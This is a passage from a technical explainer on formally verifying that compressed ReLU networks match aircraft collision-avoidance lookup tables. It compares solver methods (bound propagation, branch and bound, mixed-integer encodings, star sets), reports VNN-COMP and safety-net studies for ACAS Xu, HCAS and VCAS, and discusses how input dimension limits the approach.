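The reference function also needs two lines. On [0, 1], x² lies above its tangent at the midpoint, x − 0.25, and below the chord between its endpoints, x. The error is then at most x − (x − 0.25) = 0.25. The lower limit depends on λ. With a slope of 0 or 1 it is −0.5, but with a slope of 0.5 the two x terms cancel and it is −0.25. The range has shrunk from [−1, 1] to [−0.25, 0.25] without any splitting, but the answer is still "unknown".

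PyRAT, the solver that Lemesle and colleagues describe, can also use zonotopes, which represent each quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5t₁. Both occurrences of x in x − x use the same t₁, so they cancel. Each undecided neuron adds a new variable to represent its uncertainty. For the x² network, zonotopes also give [−0.25, 0.25].

### Branch and bound

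When the bounds are too loose, the solver splits the region and tries again:

1. Take a region from the list, which at first contains only the whole domain.
2. Run the network and the reference function on some inputs in the region. If one of them violates the requirement, report it and stop.
3. Bound the error over the region. If the bound is within the tolerance, discard the region.
4. Otherwise, split the region and put the parts on the list.

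An empty list means that the requirement holds everywhere. The algorithm returns "unknown" only if it runs out of time or memory first.

For the x² network with linear bounds, one split is enough to prove the requirement. The split is at 0.5, where the second neuron switches, so neither half contains an undecided neuron and the solver has an exact formula for the network on each. On the lower half, N(x) = 0.5x, and x² lies between its tangent at 0.25, which is 0.5x − 0.0625, and its chord, which is 0.5x. The error therefore lies in [0, 0.0625]. The upper half gives the same range. The two regions also prove the requirement at a tolerance of 0.0625, which neither interval arithmetic nor a Lipschitz constant can do. At a tolerance of 0.06, the midpoint of the lower half is a counterexample, because the error there is 0.0625.

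With interval arithmetic instead of linear bounds, repeated halving ends with 83 intervals. Their widths range from 1/8 near x = 0, where the error is small, to 1/256 around x = 0.75, where there is little margin. The total is still far fewer than 200 because the algorithm splits an interval only when it can't prove the bound on it.

Solvers can also split on a neuron. One branch assumes the neuron's sum is at least zero and the other assumes it is at most zero, so the neuron has an exact formula in both. In the x² network, splitting on the second neuron gives the same two halves. In a network with five inputs, each neuron switches along a surface that cuts through the domain at an angle, so the branches are no longer boxes. A network with 300 undecided neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off. The solver eliminates most of them in large groups, since a single bound can rule out every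 combination that starts with the same few choices.

The better kind of split depends mainly on the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of n inputs divides a region into 2ⁿ boxes, or 32 for five inputs. In each box, the sums in the first layer vary only half as much, which usually narrows the ranges in later layers too. This settles many undecided neurons at once and brings the two lines closer together for those still undecided. For an image with 10,000 pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes only one of up to 10,000 terms in a neuron's sum, while halving them all would create 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes. Splitting on a neuron removes that neuron's uncertainty regardless of the number of inputs.

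Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT follows this pattern, splitting inputs for small networks and neurons for large ones. A MathWorks example likewise configures α,β-CROWN, a solver built on CROWN, to split inputs when it checks an ACAS Xu network.

Where the solver splits also matters. In the x² network, the kink happens to be at the midpoint of the domain. If the kink were at 0.4 instead, splitting at the midpoint would leave one undecided neuron in the lower half, and the solver would probably need to split that half further. Solvers therefore use heuristics to estimate which input or neuron causes most of the looseness in the bound.

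### Exact encodings

A ReLU network can also become part of an optimisation problem with no approximation at all. In a mixed-integer linear program, every constraint is linear but some variables may take only whole values. Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, a presentation of work at Airbus, gives the usual encoding. For a neuron with sum z between l and u and output a, a variable δ is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

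- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z
- a ≤ uδ
- a ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 0, the constraints force a to be 0 and z to be at most 0. If δ = 1, they force a to equal z and z to be at least 0. The solver combines these constraints with the limits on the inputs and the condition for a violation, then looks for values that satisfy them all. Any solution contains a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the requirement holds.

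For the second neuron of the x² network, the last two constraints become a ≤ 0.5δ and a ≤ x − 0.5δ. If δ could take any value between 0 and 1, adding the two would give a ≤ 0.5x, the same upper line as in linear bound propagation. Mixed-integer solvers start from this relaxed problem, then branch on the values of δ to make each one 0 or 1. Before solving, they use linear bounds to find l and u. A neuron that these bounds show to be always on or always off needs no δ.

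Venus is a solver of this kind. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues applied it to a Boeing network for deciding whether an aircraft should abandon a landing because of traffic on the ground. The network has 8 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. Its output neuron converts a sum into a collision probability with an S-shaped function that Venus does not support, so Kouvaros and colleagues set the threshold on the sum instead. A sum of at least ln 3, or about 1.10, is equivalent to a probability of at least 0.75. Each query took less than a second but covered only a small neighbourhood of one of 100 simulated situations, not the whole domain. On a Boeing image classifier with about 100,000 neurons, queries took from 40 minutes to more than two hours.

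Exact solving is usually the last step because it takes the most computation. Ducoffe describes running a gradient search, then CROWN, then a mixed-integer solver. The network predicts 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, and the team checked whether its outputs stayed within limits under small changes to each of 1,000 test inputs. About 45% of the inputs failed. The gradient search found all the failures, and after CROWN few inputs were left for the mixed-integer solver.

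Reluplex, the 2017 algorithm of Katz and colleagues, gets an exact answer differently, by extending the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs broken constraints one at a time. Reluplex can also repair the ReLU relation. It first lets a neuron's sum and output take values that do not match, then changes one to fit the other. It splits the neuron into its on and off cases only if repeated repairs fail.

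We can see this by asking whether the x² network can output at least 0.9 when x is at most 0.9. We call the second neuron's sum z and its output a.

1. The linear constraints are z = x − 0.5 and N = 0.5x + a, with a at least 0. The values x = 0.9, z = 0.4, a = 0.45 and N = 0.9 satisfy them, but a should equal z.
2. Lowering a to 0.4 lowers N to 0.85, which is too small. Raising z to 0.45 raises x to 0.95, which is too large.
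3. The algorithm splits the neuron. If it is on, N = 1.5x − 0.5, which is at most 0.85. If it is off, x is at most 0.5 and N is at most 0.25.

Neither case can reach 0.9, so no counterexample exists. A network with 300 neurons would take far more steps, but many of its neurons may never need a split.

Both exact methods are complete, so with unlimited time and exact arithmetic they never return "unknown". In practice they can time out. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption, no exact method can be fast on every network, even after random noise is added to the weights.

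### Putting the reference function into the query

Most solvers accept only linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, so the engineer has to express the reference function in linear pieces. This is easy for a table with nearest-point lookup, because the reference value is constant within each cell. The engineer writes one query per cell, with the cell's limits on the inputs and two fixed limits on the output. If only the advisory matters, the network may give any advisory that the table gives in the region. Lemesle and colleagues write this condition as N(x) ⊆ LUT(x), where LUT is the lookup table.

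Interpolation with one input gives a straight line in each cell, which is already linear. With two inputs, the formula contains the product st, where s and t are the fractions of the way across the cell. Let D = v₀₀ − v₁₀ − v₀₁ + v₁₁, which measures how far the four corner values are from lying in a plane. The interpolated value is exactly

a linear formula in s and t, plus D(s − ½)(t − ½)

The last term is at most |D|/4 in magnitude, so two parallel planes enclose the interpolation. If the corners of a cell in a fuel table hold 400, 440, 410 and 454 kg, then D is 4 kg and the planes are within 1 kg of the interpolated value. If the tolerance requires a smaller distance, halving both sides of the cell reduces D to 1 kg in each quarter and the distance to 0.25 kg.

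With five inputs, a cell has 32 corners and the formula contains 26 different products. The engineer can enclose the whole interpolation between two planes, which is simpler than enclosing each product separately. A plane that is at or below the table's value at all 32 corners is at or below the interpolation everywhere in the cell, because at any point both are averages of their corner values with the same weights. The engineer can find a close plane below the interpolation by solving a small linear program, and one above it by solving another.

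Older versions of the query language could not relate an output to an input, so they could not express a condition such as "within 1 kg of this plane". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a workaround in a test problem that compares a taxiing controller with a set of linear models. The problem's designers added connections that carry the inputs unchanged to the output, then a final layer that combines them with the network's output. The same construction can subtract a plane from a network's output, so the solver only has to bound a single number, the error.

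For a reference function given by a formula, *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* uses local Taylor models. Around the centre c of a box, the method writes the reference function as

g(x) = g(c) + ∇g(c)(x − c) + r

where ∇g(c) is the gradient at the centre and r is a remainder. Limits on the second derivatives give limits on r over the box. Everything else is linear in x, so a complete solver for ReLU networks can check whether the error could exceed the tolerance for any permitted r. The method uses Marabou 2.0, which, like Reluplex, extends the simplex method.

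The method splits a box without running the solver if the range of r is wider than the tolerance. It also splits a box if the solver reports an input that breaks the relaxed requirement but not the real one, because the remainder caused that failure. To choose which side to halve, it moves a short distance from the centre along each input in turn and picks the input with the largest Taylor model error. It checks each output separately because an output that depends almost linearly on the inputs needs few boxes.

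In the x² example, the general formula for the remainder r limits its size but not its sign. On an interval of width h, it gives a range from −h²/4 to h²/4, although r is never negative for x². The method first splits [0, 1] and both halves without running the solver. On the quarter from 0 to 0.25, the solver can report x = 0.25, where the relaxed error is 0.094. The real error there is 0.0625, so the method splits again, and it finishes with 12 intervals. Dividing each half of the domain into three equal parts would have been better, giving an upper limit of 0.0694 on the error with only six intervals.

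| Method for the x² network at tolerance 0.07 | Intervals in the proof |
|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, equal widths | 200 |
| Interval arithmetic, halving undecided intervals | 83 |
| Taylor model with a two-sided remainder, halving | 12 |
| Taylor model with a two-sided remainder, three equal parts per half | 6 |
| Tangent and chord, one split at 0.5 | 2 |

*Certified Neural Approximations* compares its method with dReal, a solver that handles nonlinear formulas directly. The networks in this table have three hidden layers of 64 neurons, and dReal had a limit of one hour:

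| Reference function | Inputs | Taylor models | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 3.1 s | 459 s |
| Nonlinear oscillator | 1 | 4.8 s | 235 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 47 s | Timeout |
| Steam governor | 3 | 160 s | Timeout |
| Two-dimensional sine system | 2 | 193 s | Timeout |

On the nine systems with networks of this size, the Taylor method proved every requirement, while dReal timed out on seven. dReal was faster on three of the smallest networks. For a water tank network with 12 neurons, dReal took 0.017 seconds and the Taylor method took 1.02 seconds, mainly because the Taylor method has to translate the network for Marabou.

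A harder experiment used a large network, with five layers of 1,024 neurons, as the reference function. It had been trained on the Lorenz system, three equations known for chaotic behaviour. The smaller network had five layers of 128 neurons, which reduced the stored numbers from about 4.2 million to 67,000. A ReLU network has no second derivatives at its kinks, so the method enclosed the large network with linear bounds from CROWN instead of a Taylor model. The tolerance was 0.6, which is tight because the Lorenz equations produce values of about ±1,000 over this domain. The check covered 3.5 million boxes and took 89 hours on a desktop computer.

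These times give a rough idea of how long it would take to check a table. The Lorenz run averaged about 0.09 seconds per box. Each HCAS network covers 31 × 40 × 40 = 49,600 cells, and all 40 cover about 2 million. At the same rate, one query per cell would take about two days in total. It would take less time with smaller networks and more if some cells need splitting.

The Taylor method can also certify part of a domain. In another experiment, a network with two inputs had to predict the next 50 states of a system to within 0.1. Its mean squared error on validation data was only 0.002, yet the check found 1,955 counterexamples. The check also certified 97.2% of the domain, and took 64 minutes in total. A solver that stopped at the first counterexample would have shown only that the requirement was false.

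### Reluplex and ACAS Xu, then and now

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on the 45 ACAS Xu prototype networks with the ten standard properties, none of which compares a network with the table it replaces. Each network gives the advisory with the lowest score. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to be at most 1,500 whenever the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second. Property 6 requires the advisory to be clear of conflict when the intruder is far enough away. Property 9, which Jia and Rinard used for their comparison, requires a strong left turn and applies to one network.

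According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Reluplex still showed that an exact proof was possible for a 300-neuron network that might be used in an aircraft.

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these solvers, still uses the same networks and properties. It checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2026, each query had a time limit of 116 seconds on a rented cloud machine, and most teams chose one with a graphics processor. These were the results for the leading tools and for two others discussed below:

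| Tool | Proved | Refuted | Solved, of 186 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 184 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 183 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 177 |

Three tools therefore settled all 186 queries, some of which had once taken days, within the limit of 116 seconds each. Even if every query had used the full limit, the set would have taken just under six hours, and the actual total was presumably much shorter. The improvement comes partly from better hardware and partly from better algorithms, since the best tools in 2026 combined linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. Among the lower-ranked tools, Agate, an early prototype, gave 46 wrong or unsupported answers on this set and nnenum gave one, which is why solver errors need separate attention.

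The 47 refuted queries, about a quarter of the total, reflect real violations. The competition confirms each one by running the network on the reported input. A refuted property is less alarming than it sounds because the violation may be tiny or confined to a small region, but one counterexample does not show whether it is.

### Finding every disagreement

NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can answer that question. A star set describes a region by a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far one may move along each. Applying a layer's weights and biases to a star set gives exactly another star set. When a neuron is undecided, the exact version splits the set into one part where the neuron is on and one where it is off. At the end, each part has an exact linear formula for every output. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV first tries random inputs, then approximate star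 sets, and uses the exact version only if these do not settle the query. If the requirement is false, the exact version can construct the complete set of counterexamples.

For a network that replaces a table, this set is the part of the domain where compression has changed the advisory. Suppose the x² network supplies the score for a left turn, the score for a right turn is always 0.3, and the higher score wins. The table advises right below 0.5 and left above it. The star-set method cuts the domain at 0.5, where the second neuron switches:

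- From 0 to 0.5, the left score is 0.5x, which is at most 0.25. The network advises right, as the table does.
- From 0.5 to 1, the left score is 1.5x − 0.5, which exceeds 0.3 only when x is above 0.533. The network advises right between 0.5 and 0.533, where the table advises left.

The disagreement covers exactly the strip from 0.5 to 0.533. With more inputs, the disagreement is a set of flat-sided regions, each described by linear inequalities. The engineer can measure how large these regions are and how close they come to the aircraft. Each undecided neuron can double the number of parts, so the exact method works best on small cells in which most neurons are decided.

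## Handling the regions where the check fails

The first check of a whole domain usually leaves some regions unverified, either because the solver found a counterexample or because it could not decide. The engineer can split these regions further, retrain the network, argue that the aircraft can tolerate the error, or keep the reference function in those regions.

The x² network is a convenient test case for all of these. With a tolerance of 0.06, it fails the check between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8, and passes everywhere else.

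### Splitting the region

After an "unknown", splitting is the natural first step, because the region may contain no failure at all and splitting leaves the network as it is. If the region does contain a counterexample, splitting cannot remove it, but it does show how far the failure extends. Dividing the domain of the x² network into equal cells gives:

| Cells | Cells containing a failure | Share of the domain |
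|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |
| 64 | 16 | 25% |
| 128 | 28 | 22% |

The failures cover 20% of the domain, so the share of the domain inside failing cells can never fall below that. Going from 4 cells to 16 greatly reduces that share without adding failing cells. Dividing further adds failing cells but barely changes the share, which is not worthwhile if the aircraft has to store something for each failing cell. With five inputs, the number of failing cells can grow much faster.

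### Retraining with counterexamples

Retraining tries to remove the failure from the network itself, so it adds no code or memory to the aircraft. The usual loop is:

1. Verify the network and collect the counterexamples.
2. Compute the reference function's output at each counterexample and at other inputs from the same failing region.
3. Add these inputs to the training data and continue training from the current weights.
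4. Verify the new network over the whole domain.
5. Repeat until the check passes or the time runs out.

Step 2 adds neighbouring inputs because a single input among hundreds of thousands has little effect on the network's weights. If the developers already train on every grid point, only counterexamples between grid points add information. When a counterexample is at a grid point, the developers can only increase its weight in the loss.

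The x² network is 0.0625 too high at 0.25 and 0.75. Retraining on these inputs might change the output bias from 0 to −0.03125, which lowers the output by 0.03125 everywhere. The error then stays between −0.03125 and 0.03125, well within the tolerance. But the new network is too low at 0, 0.5 and 1, where the old one was exact, so it no longer satisfies the one-sided bound N(x) ≥ g(x). Step 4 therefore has to cover the whole domain.

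The loop may never finish. Correcting one region can cause a failure in another, the network may be too small to approximate the function, and no continuous network can reproduce a jump in a nearest-point table.

Checks that Pagetti reports for ACAS Xu suggest how much training can help. They cover four sets of networks on the same 304,000 boxes. With aircraft speeds fixed, the boxes divide the possible distances, bearings and relative headings along the table's grid. A box passes if every advisory the network gives in it is one that the table also gives somewhere in that box.

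| Networks, as Pagetti labels them | Verification time | Boxes proved | Boxes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 5 days | 254,670 (84%) | 49,330 |
| Adversarial | 17 hours | 286,023 (94%) | 17,977 |
| Corner | 32 hours | 272,212 (90%) | 31,788 |
| deellip | 26 minutes | 280,000 (92%) | 24,000 |

Pagetti does not describe the training. "Adversarial" training normally adds inputs chosen to make the network fail, which is close to retraining with counterexamples. The adversarial networks left 64% fewer boxes than the Reluplex ones. The last label probably refers to DEEL-LIP, a software library for training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. That limit would help explain why the networks with this label took 26 minutes to check instead of days. Even the best set of networks left about 18,000 boxes, so training alone was not enough.

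### Relaxing the tolerance

Raising the tolerance for the x² network from 0.06 to 0.0625 lets the network meet the requirement unchanged. This is legitimate if the original figure was stricter than the aircraft needs. The justification has to come from how the output is used. For example, a fuel gauge might need to be accurate to 10 kg when the tank is nearly empty but only to 50 kg when it is full, and an engineer could then relax the tolerance only for a full tank. If the only reason for the new figure is that the network passes with it, the engineer has no safety argument.

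For advisories, an engineer can measure how bad each disagreement is by the table's own scores. Suppose the table scores a strong left turn at 10.00 and a weak left turn at 9.99, and the network advises the weak turn. By the table's reckoning this costs 0.01 points. A relaxed requirement could therefore be:

for every x in B, the table's score for the network's advisory is at most c below the table's best score

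The scores estimate the total value of an encounter, assuming every later advisory is the best one. If an encounter involves 40 decisions and each loses at most c, the expected loss over the encounter is at most 40c. This bound holds only within the model that produced the table, and only if the scores are accurate. The bound would still separate harmless disagreements from serious ones, such as a right turn where a left turn scores much better in the table. The earliest study of safety nets for ACAS Xu found that the scores are very close at very short range, so some disagreements near the intruder may cause only a small loss by this measure.

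### Keeping the table where the network fails

A safety net uses the reference function in the failing regions and the network everywhere else. The software on the aircraft has three parts: the network, a stored extract of the original table, and a check module. For each input, the check module searches a list of failing regions. If the input is in one of them, the software looks up the output in the table. Otherwise, it runs the network.

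For the x² network, an extract of four entries is enough: 0.04 at x = 0.2, 0.09 at 0.3, 0.49 at 0.7 and 0.64 at 0.8. The software interpolates between the two nearest entries when x is between 0.2 and 0.3 or between 0.7 and 0.8. The interpolation error is at most 0.0025, so the combined system meets the tolerance of 0.06 everywhere.

This design does not need a complete solver, because an engineer can treat every "unknown" as a failure and store the table's values for that region. If the network was right there, this wastes some memory but does no harm.

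However, the output can jump where the software switches from the network to the table. Just below x = 0.2, the network outputs 0.1, and just above it the extract gives 0.04, which would make a fuel gauge jump visibly. To avoid this, the software can blend the two outputs over a strip just outside the failing region, where both are within the tolerance, so any weighted average of them is too. Advisories are a choice among a few options, so the software cannot blend them.

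### The first safety net for ACAS Xu

*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) applies this design to the horizontal advisories. Each box is a cell of the table's grid. At every point in a box, the network must give one of the advisories that the table gives at the box's corners.

With all five inputs, there are 36,784,000 boxes. (The paper writes this as "36,784.10⁶", with a decimal comma.) To make this manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speed of the system's own aircraft at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, and considered only encounters with no time left until loss of vertical separation. That left the 304,000 three-dimensional boxes that Pagetti also used.

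DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, was run first on all the boxes and took about 15 minutes for each of three designs. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, were then run on the boxes that DeepPoly had left undecided, which took between 48 and 63 hours per design. DeepPoly succeeded quickly where the scores were far apart. The exact solvers did most of their work in the areas where the system tells the aircraft to turn.

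The networks were also less accurate near the intruder. More than 10,000 feet away, 95% of the table's advisories are "clear of conflict", so the network has little to learn there. Within 5,000 feet, only 15% are "clear of conflict" and 74% are strong left or right turns. The aircraft may therefore use the extract more often in a close encounter than the extract's small size suggests.

One of the two designs that Damour and colleagues selected had six hidden layers of 50 neurons each, and the other had four hidden layers that narrowed from 128 neurons to 16. According to Christensen and colleagues, these networks agreed with the table at 95.4% and 95.8% of grid points. These figures don't give the share of boxes that passed.

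The reported memory sizes are contradictory. Christensen and colleagues cite about 122 MB and 218 MB for the networks, and 162 kB and 39 kB for the extracts. The network sizes can't be right for designs this small:

| Design | Stored numbers per network | 45 networks at 4 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 50 | 13,305 | 2.4 MB |
| 128, 64, 32, 16 | 11,717 | 2.1 MB |

The error seems to come from the 2021 paper, which states that earlier researchers had compressed the table to 150 MB. A year earlier, one of its co-authors had given a figure of 2.4 MB for such networks in *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (Claviere, 2020). The 2021 paper also says the failing boxes take up about a tenth as much memory as the networks. An extract of 162 kB is about a fifteenth of 2.4 MB, which roughly fits, but less than a seven-hundredth of 122 MB.

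The size of the extracts is unclear. Damour and colleagues store the lowest and highest corners of each failing box as six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. At one point, they give totals of 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB for the two designs, which would mean only about 170 failing boxes each. The figures of 162 kB and 39 kB correspond to about 6,750 and 1,625 boxes, which are easier to reconcile with networks that disagree with the table at more than 4% of the grid points. The 24 bytes cover only the box's limits, so storing the table's scores for the box takes more memory.

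The fixed speeds are a more serious limitation than the confusion over units. Damour and colleagues argue that their speeds are the worst case most of the time, since the decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. But ACAS Xu also covers much faster aircraft. In the near mid-air collision that Bak and Tran found by searching backwards, the system's own aircraft was flying more than twice as fast as in this check.

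Pagetti's later results include the speeds and cover 36.8 million boxes. The adversarial networks passed the check on 93.4% of them after 29 days of computation, and the deellip networks passed on 92.9% after three days. The adversarial networks did not pass on about 2.43 million boxes. Storing two corners for each of these would take 40 bytes per box, or 97 MB, around 40 times the size of the networks. A more compact check module could store one bit for each of the 36.8 million boxes to mark whether it failed. This would take 4.6 MB, plus the space for the table's scores for the failing boxes.

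### The German Aerospace Center's study

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) built safety nets for both HCAS and VCAS and released the code. They ran each of the 40 HCAS and nine VCAS networks on every grid state, rather than using boxes, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network got it wrong.

They also searched for the network design that would make the complete system smallest. A larger network takes more memory but makes fewer errors, and so needs a smaller table. They varied four things:

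- the activation function: ReLU, or one of two alternatives, LeakyReLU and GELU
- the number of hidden layers: 2, 3, 5 or 7
- the number of neurons per layer: 25, 50, 100, 150 or 200
- the training target: the table's scores, or 1 for the best advisory and 0 for the others

These choices give 120 designs, and training each one five times makes 600 runs for every part of the table. ReLU networks needed the smallest tables. Three to five hidden layers worked best. The typical result stopped improving beyond 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and the runs varied more.

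Training on 1s and 0s reduced the median share of states in the table by at least a factor of ten compared with training on the scores. In 2021, Damour and colleagues had found that training on the scores worked better. Christensen and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study having tried 1s and 0s on only one large design. But a network trained on 1s and 0s does not output the table's scores, so it would not suit the full ACAS Xu, which adds up scores before it picks an advisory.

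The final HCAS system used three hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the final VCAS system used five. Training took about 77 hours for HCAS and 269 for VCAS.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid states, all networks | 2,151,680 | 36,481,185 |
| States the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States in the stored table | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Stored table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
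| Combined size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Mean time per advisory, CPU | 20.2 µs | 46.4 µs |
| Mean time per advisory, GPU | 33.2 µs | 57.3 µs |

The times are far below the one second between advisories, but they are averages on a fast workstation, and an aircraft needs a limit on the slowest case. Pagetti reports that on a more modest processor, an ARM Cortex-A15, generated code for the narrowing ACAS Xu network took about 534,000 clock cycles, or roughly half a millisecond at 1 GHz. That figure doesn't include searching the stored table.

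The table makes up 99.4% of the VCAS system for three reasons. VCAS has 17 times as many grid states as HCAS, and its networks' error rate on those states is more than six times as high, so it needs about 108 times as many entries. Each entry also takes about 280 bytes, because Christensen and colleagues store the entries in a k-d tree, a general-purpose structure for finding nearby points. The four coordinates and advisory in an entry need only 17 bytes, and they estimate that storing each entry in 17 bytes would shrink the whole VCAS system to about 20 MiB.

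The high error rate for VCAS is surprising because, in the design search, the median share of states in the table was 10 to 100 times lower for VCAS than for HCAS. A few bad cases could explain this, since they can raise an average without much effect on the median. If one of the nine VCAS networks were wrong on 20% of its states and the others were perfect, the average would be 2.2%, close to the reported figure. Christensen and colleagues mention that VCAS varies more from part to part, and they expect a separate design for each part to help most for VCAS.

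They describe the savings as almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS, but both figures are relative to the 4 GiB that a full ACAS X table needs. HCAS and VCAS have smaller tables of their own, which take up about 41 MiB and 1,250 MiB at four bytes per score. The safety nets are about 9 and 6 times smaller than these tables, respectively.

A plain list of advisories would be smaller than the published safety nets and would need no network. The safety net returns only the best advisory, which fits in one byte. With one byte for every grid state, in a fixed order, the complete HCAS table takes 2.05 MiB and the complete VCAS table 34.8 MiB. With the 17-byte entries, the VCAS safety net would be smaller than the plain VCAS list, but the HCAS networks alone are already larger than the plain HCAS list. The study therefore shows that the method works on these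 tables without showing that it is necessary for them.

### What each guarantee covers

The two studies prove different things, and neither result implies the other.

| | Damour and colleagues | Christensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | The measured state | The nearest grid state |
| States checked | Every point in 304,000 boxes | Every grid state |
| Advisory required | Any that the table gives at a corner of the box | The table's advisory for that state |
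| Speeds | One fixed pair | One fixed pair |

Damour and colleagues' system gives exactly the same outputs as the table, as they write, in the 87% of boxes where all corners have the same advisory. In the other 13%, their claim may not hold, because the network may give any of the corner advisories anywhere in the box. If one corner's advisory is left and another's is right, the network can switch between them at any point, while a nearest-point table switches halfway.

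A network can pass the check and still differ from the table at a grid point. Suppose the table gives left, right and left at three neighbouring points along one input. The check allows either left or right in both cells between these points, so a network that always outputs left passes, although it is wrong at the middle point. Comparing the network with the table at every grid point would catch this error.

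The sweep covers inputs between the grid points only if each measured state is snapped to the nearest grid state before the check module or the network receives it. The box check does not require snapping. Christensen and colleagues leave the extension to continuous regions for future work.

### Whether a poor network is safe by construction

Christensen and colleagues claim that even the poorest network is safe in this design, because the table corrects every error. The claim is correct about agreement at grid states. If a line of code that always returns "clear of conflict" replaced the network, the combined system would still give the table's advisory at every grid state, provided it stored every state where the table gives a different advisory. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the sweep, the stored entries, the check module and the snapping, and not on the network.

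A poor network may also need a table larger than a plain list of advisories. The system would still be correct, but there would be no reason to build it. If the network is wrong on a share f of the states and each entry takes b bytes, the table takes fb bytes per grid state, while the plain list takes one. At 17 bytes per entry, the table for a VCAS network takes more memory than the plain list if the network is wrong on more than about 6% of the states.

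The check module must never miss a stored state, because the software would then run the network in a state where it is known to be wrong. Consulting the table unnecessarily only wastes a little time. A rounding difference could be enough to cause a miss. The HCAS grid spaces its bearings by π/20 radians, and the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of this number differ in the ninth decimal place, so a search for an exact match between them would fail. Using whole-number grid positions instead of measured values avoids the problem and saves memory.

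The stored list must also match the network as it runs on the aircraft, where different rounding may change which advisory wins a near-tie. An engineer can repeat the sweep on the flight computer, or store every state where the gap between the network's two best scores is smaller than the largest possible rounding difference, even if the advisory was correct in the sweep.

Snapping is the weakest of these assumptions, because it can change the advisory even when the software works correctly. The HCAS grid has no distances between 40,000 and 48,000 feet, so the software treats an intruder at 43,900 feet as if it were at 40,000. Snapping the time can be worse. With 51 seconds left until loss of vertical separation, the nearest HCAS network is the one for 60 seconds, so the system would act as if it had nine more seconds than it does. The original software rounds time down instead, and a developer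 who applies the nearest-state rule to every input would lose that protection against overestimating the time left.

Snapping should be harmless where all the surrounding grid states have the same advisory, and it matters most near the boundaries between advisories. MathWorks warns in *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* that interpolating the wrong way between the table's states can result in collisions. The sweep compares the network and the table only after snapping, so it cannot detect such an effect. An engineer has to simulate or analyse whole encounters to find it.

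## How input dimension and network size limit the method

Each additional input multiplies the number of points or cells to check. A larger network only slightly increases the time a sweep takes per point, but it can enormously increase the time a solver takes per region.

### Counting points and cells

With separate slope limits, the x² network needed 234 cells along its single input. The table below assumes 234 cells for every further input too. It also gives the number of states when every input is a 12-bit sensor reading, and the time to sweep them on a computer that runs the network a billion times a second. (That is about 450 times as fast as the single processor core in Jia and Rinard's experiment.)

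| Inputs | Cells, at 234 per input | States, at 12 bits per input | Time to sweep the states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 4,096 | 4 microseconds |
| 2 | 54,756 | 16.8 million | 0.02 seconds |
| 3 | 12.8 million | 69 billion | 69 seconds |
| 4 | 3.0 billion | 281 trillion | 3.3 days |
| 5 | 702 billion | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 36 years |
| 6 | 164 trillion | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 150,000 years |

A thousand such computers could check every combination of five inputs in two weeks, but six inputs would still take 150 years. Coarser readings help more. With 8 bits per input instead of 12, five inputs have about 1.1 trillion states, which one computer can check in 18 minutes.

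The cell counts are too low for a Lipschitz bound. The point farthest from a cell's corners is its center, half a diagonal away, and with d inputs the diagonal is √d times as long as the side. Keeping the same slope limit therefore requires √d times as many cells along every axis. For five inputs, that is 522 cells per axis, or about 39 trillion in total.

A solver can settle a large box in one step wherever the margin is wide, so it rarely has to divide the input space into equal cells, but each box takes much longer. The comparison of two networks trained on the Lorenz system took about 0.09 seconds per box. At that rate, 702 billion boxes would take about 2,000 years.

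In Pagetti's results for ACAS Xu, letting the two aircraft speeds vary multiplied the number of boxes by 121, a factor of 11 for each speed. The checking time rose by a factor of about 41 for the adversarial networks and about 166 for the deellip networks. If the computers were comparable, checking time grew roughly in proportion to the number of boxes.

### Why no solver is fast on every network

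Katz and colleagues proved in their work on Reluplex that verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard. A method that was fast on every network would therefore also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Their proof turns logical formulas into networks. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

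Soltanalian uses a version with four neurons per clause. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "A or B or C" adds this to the network's output:

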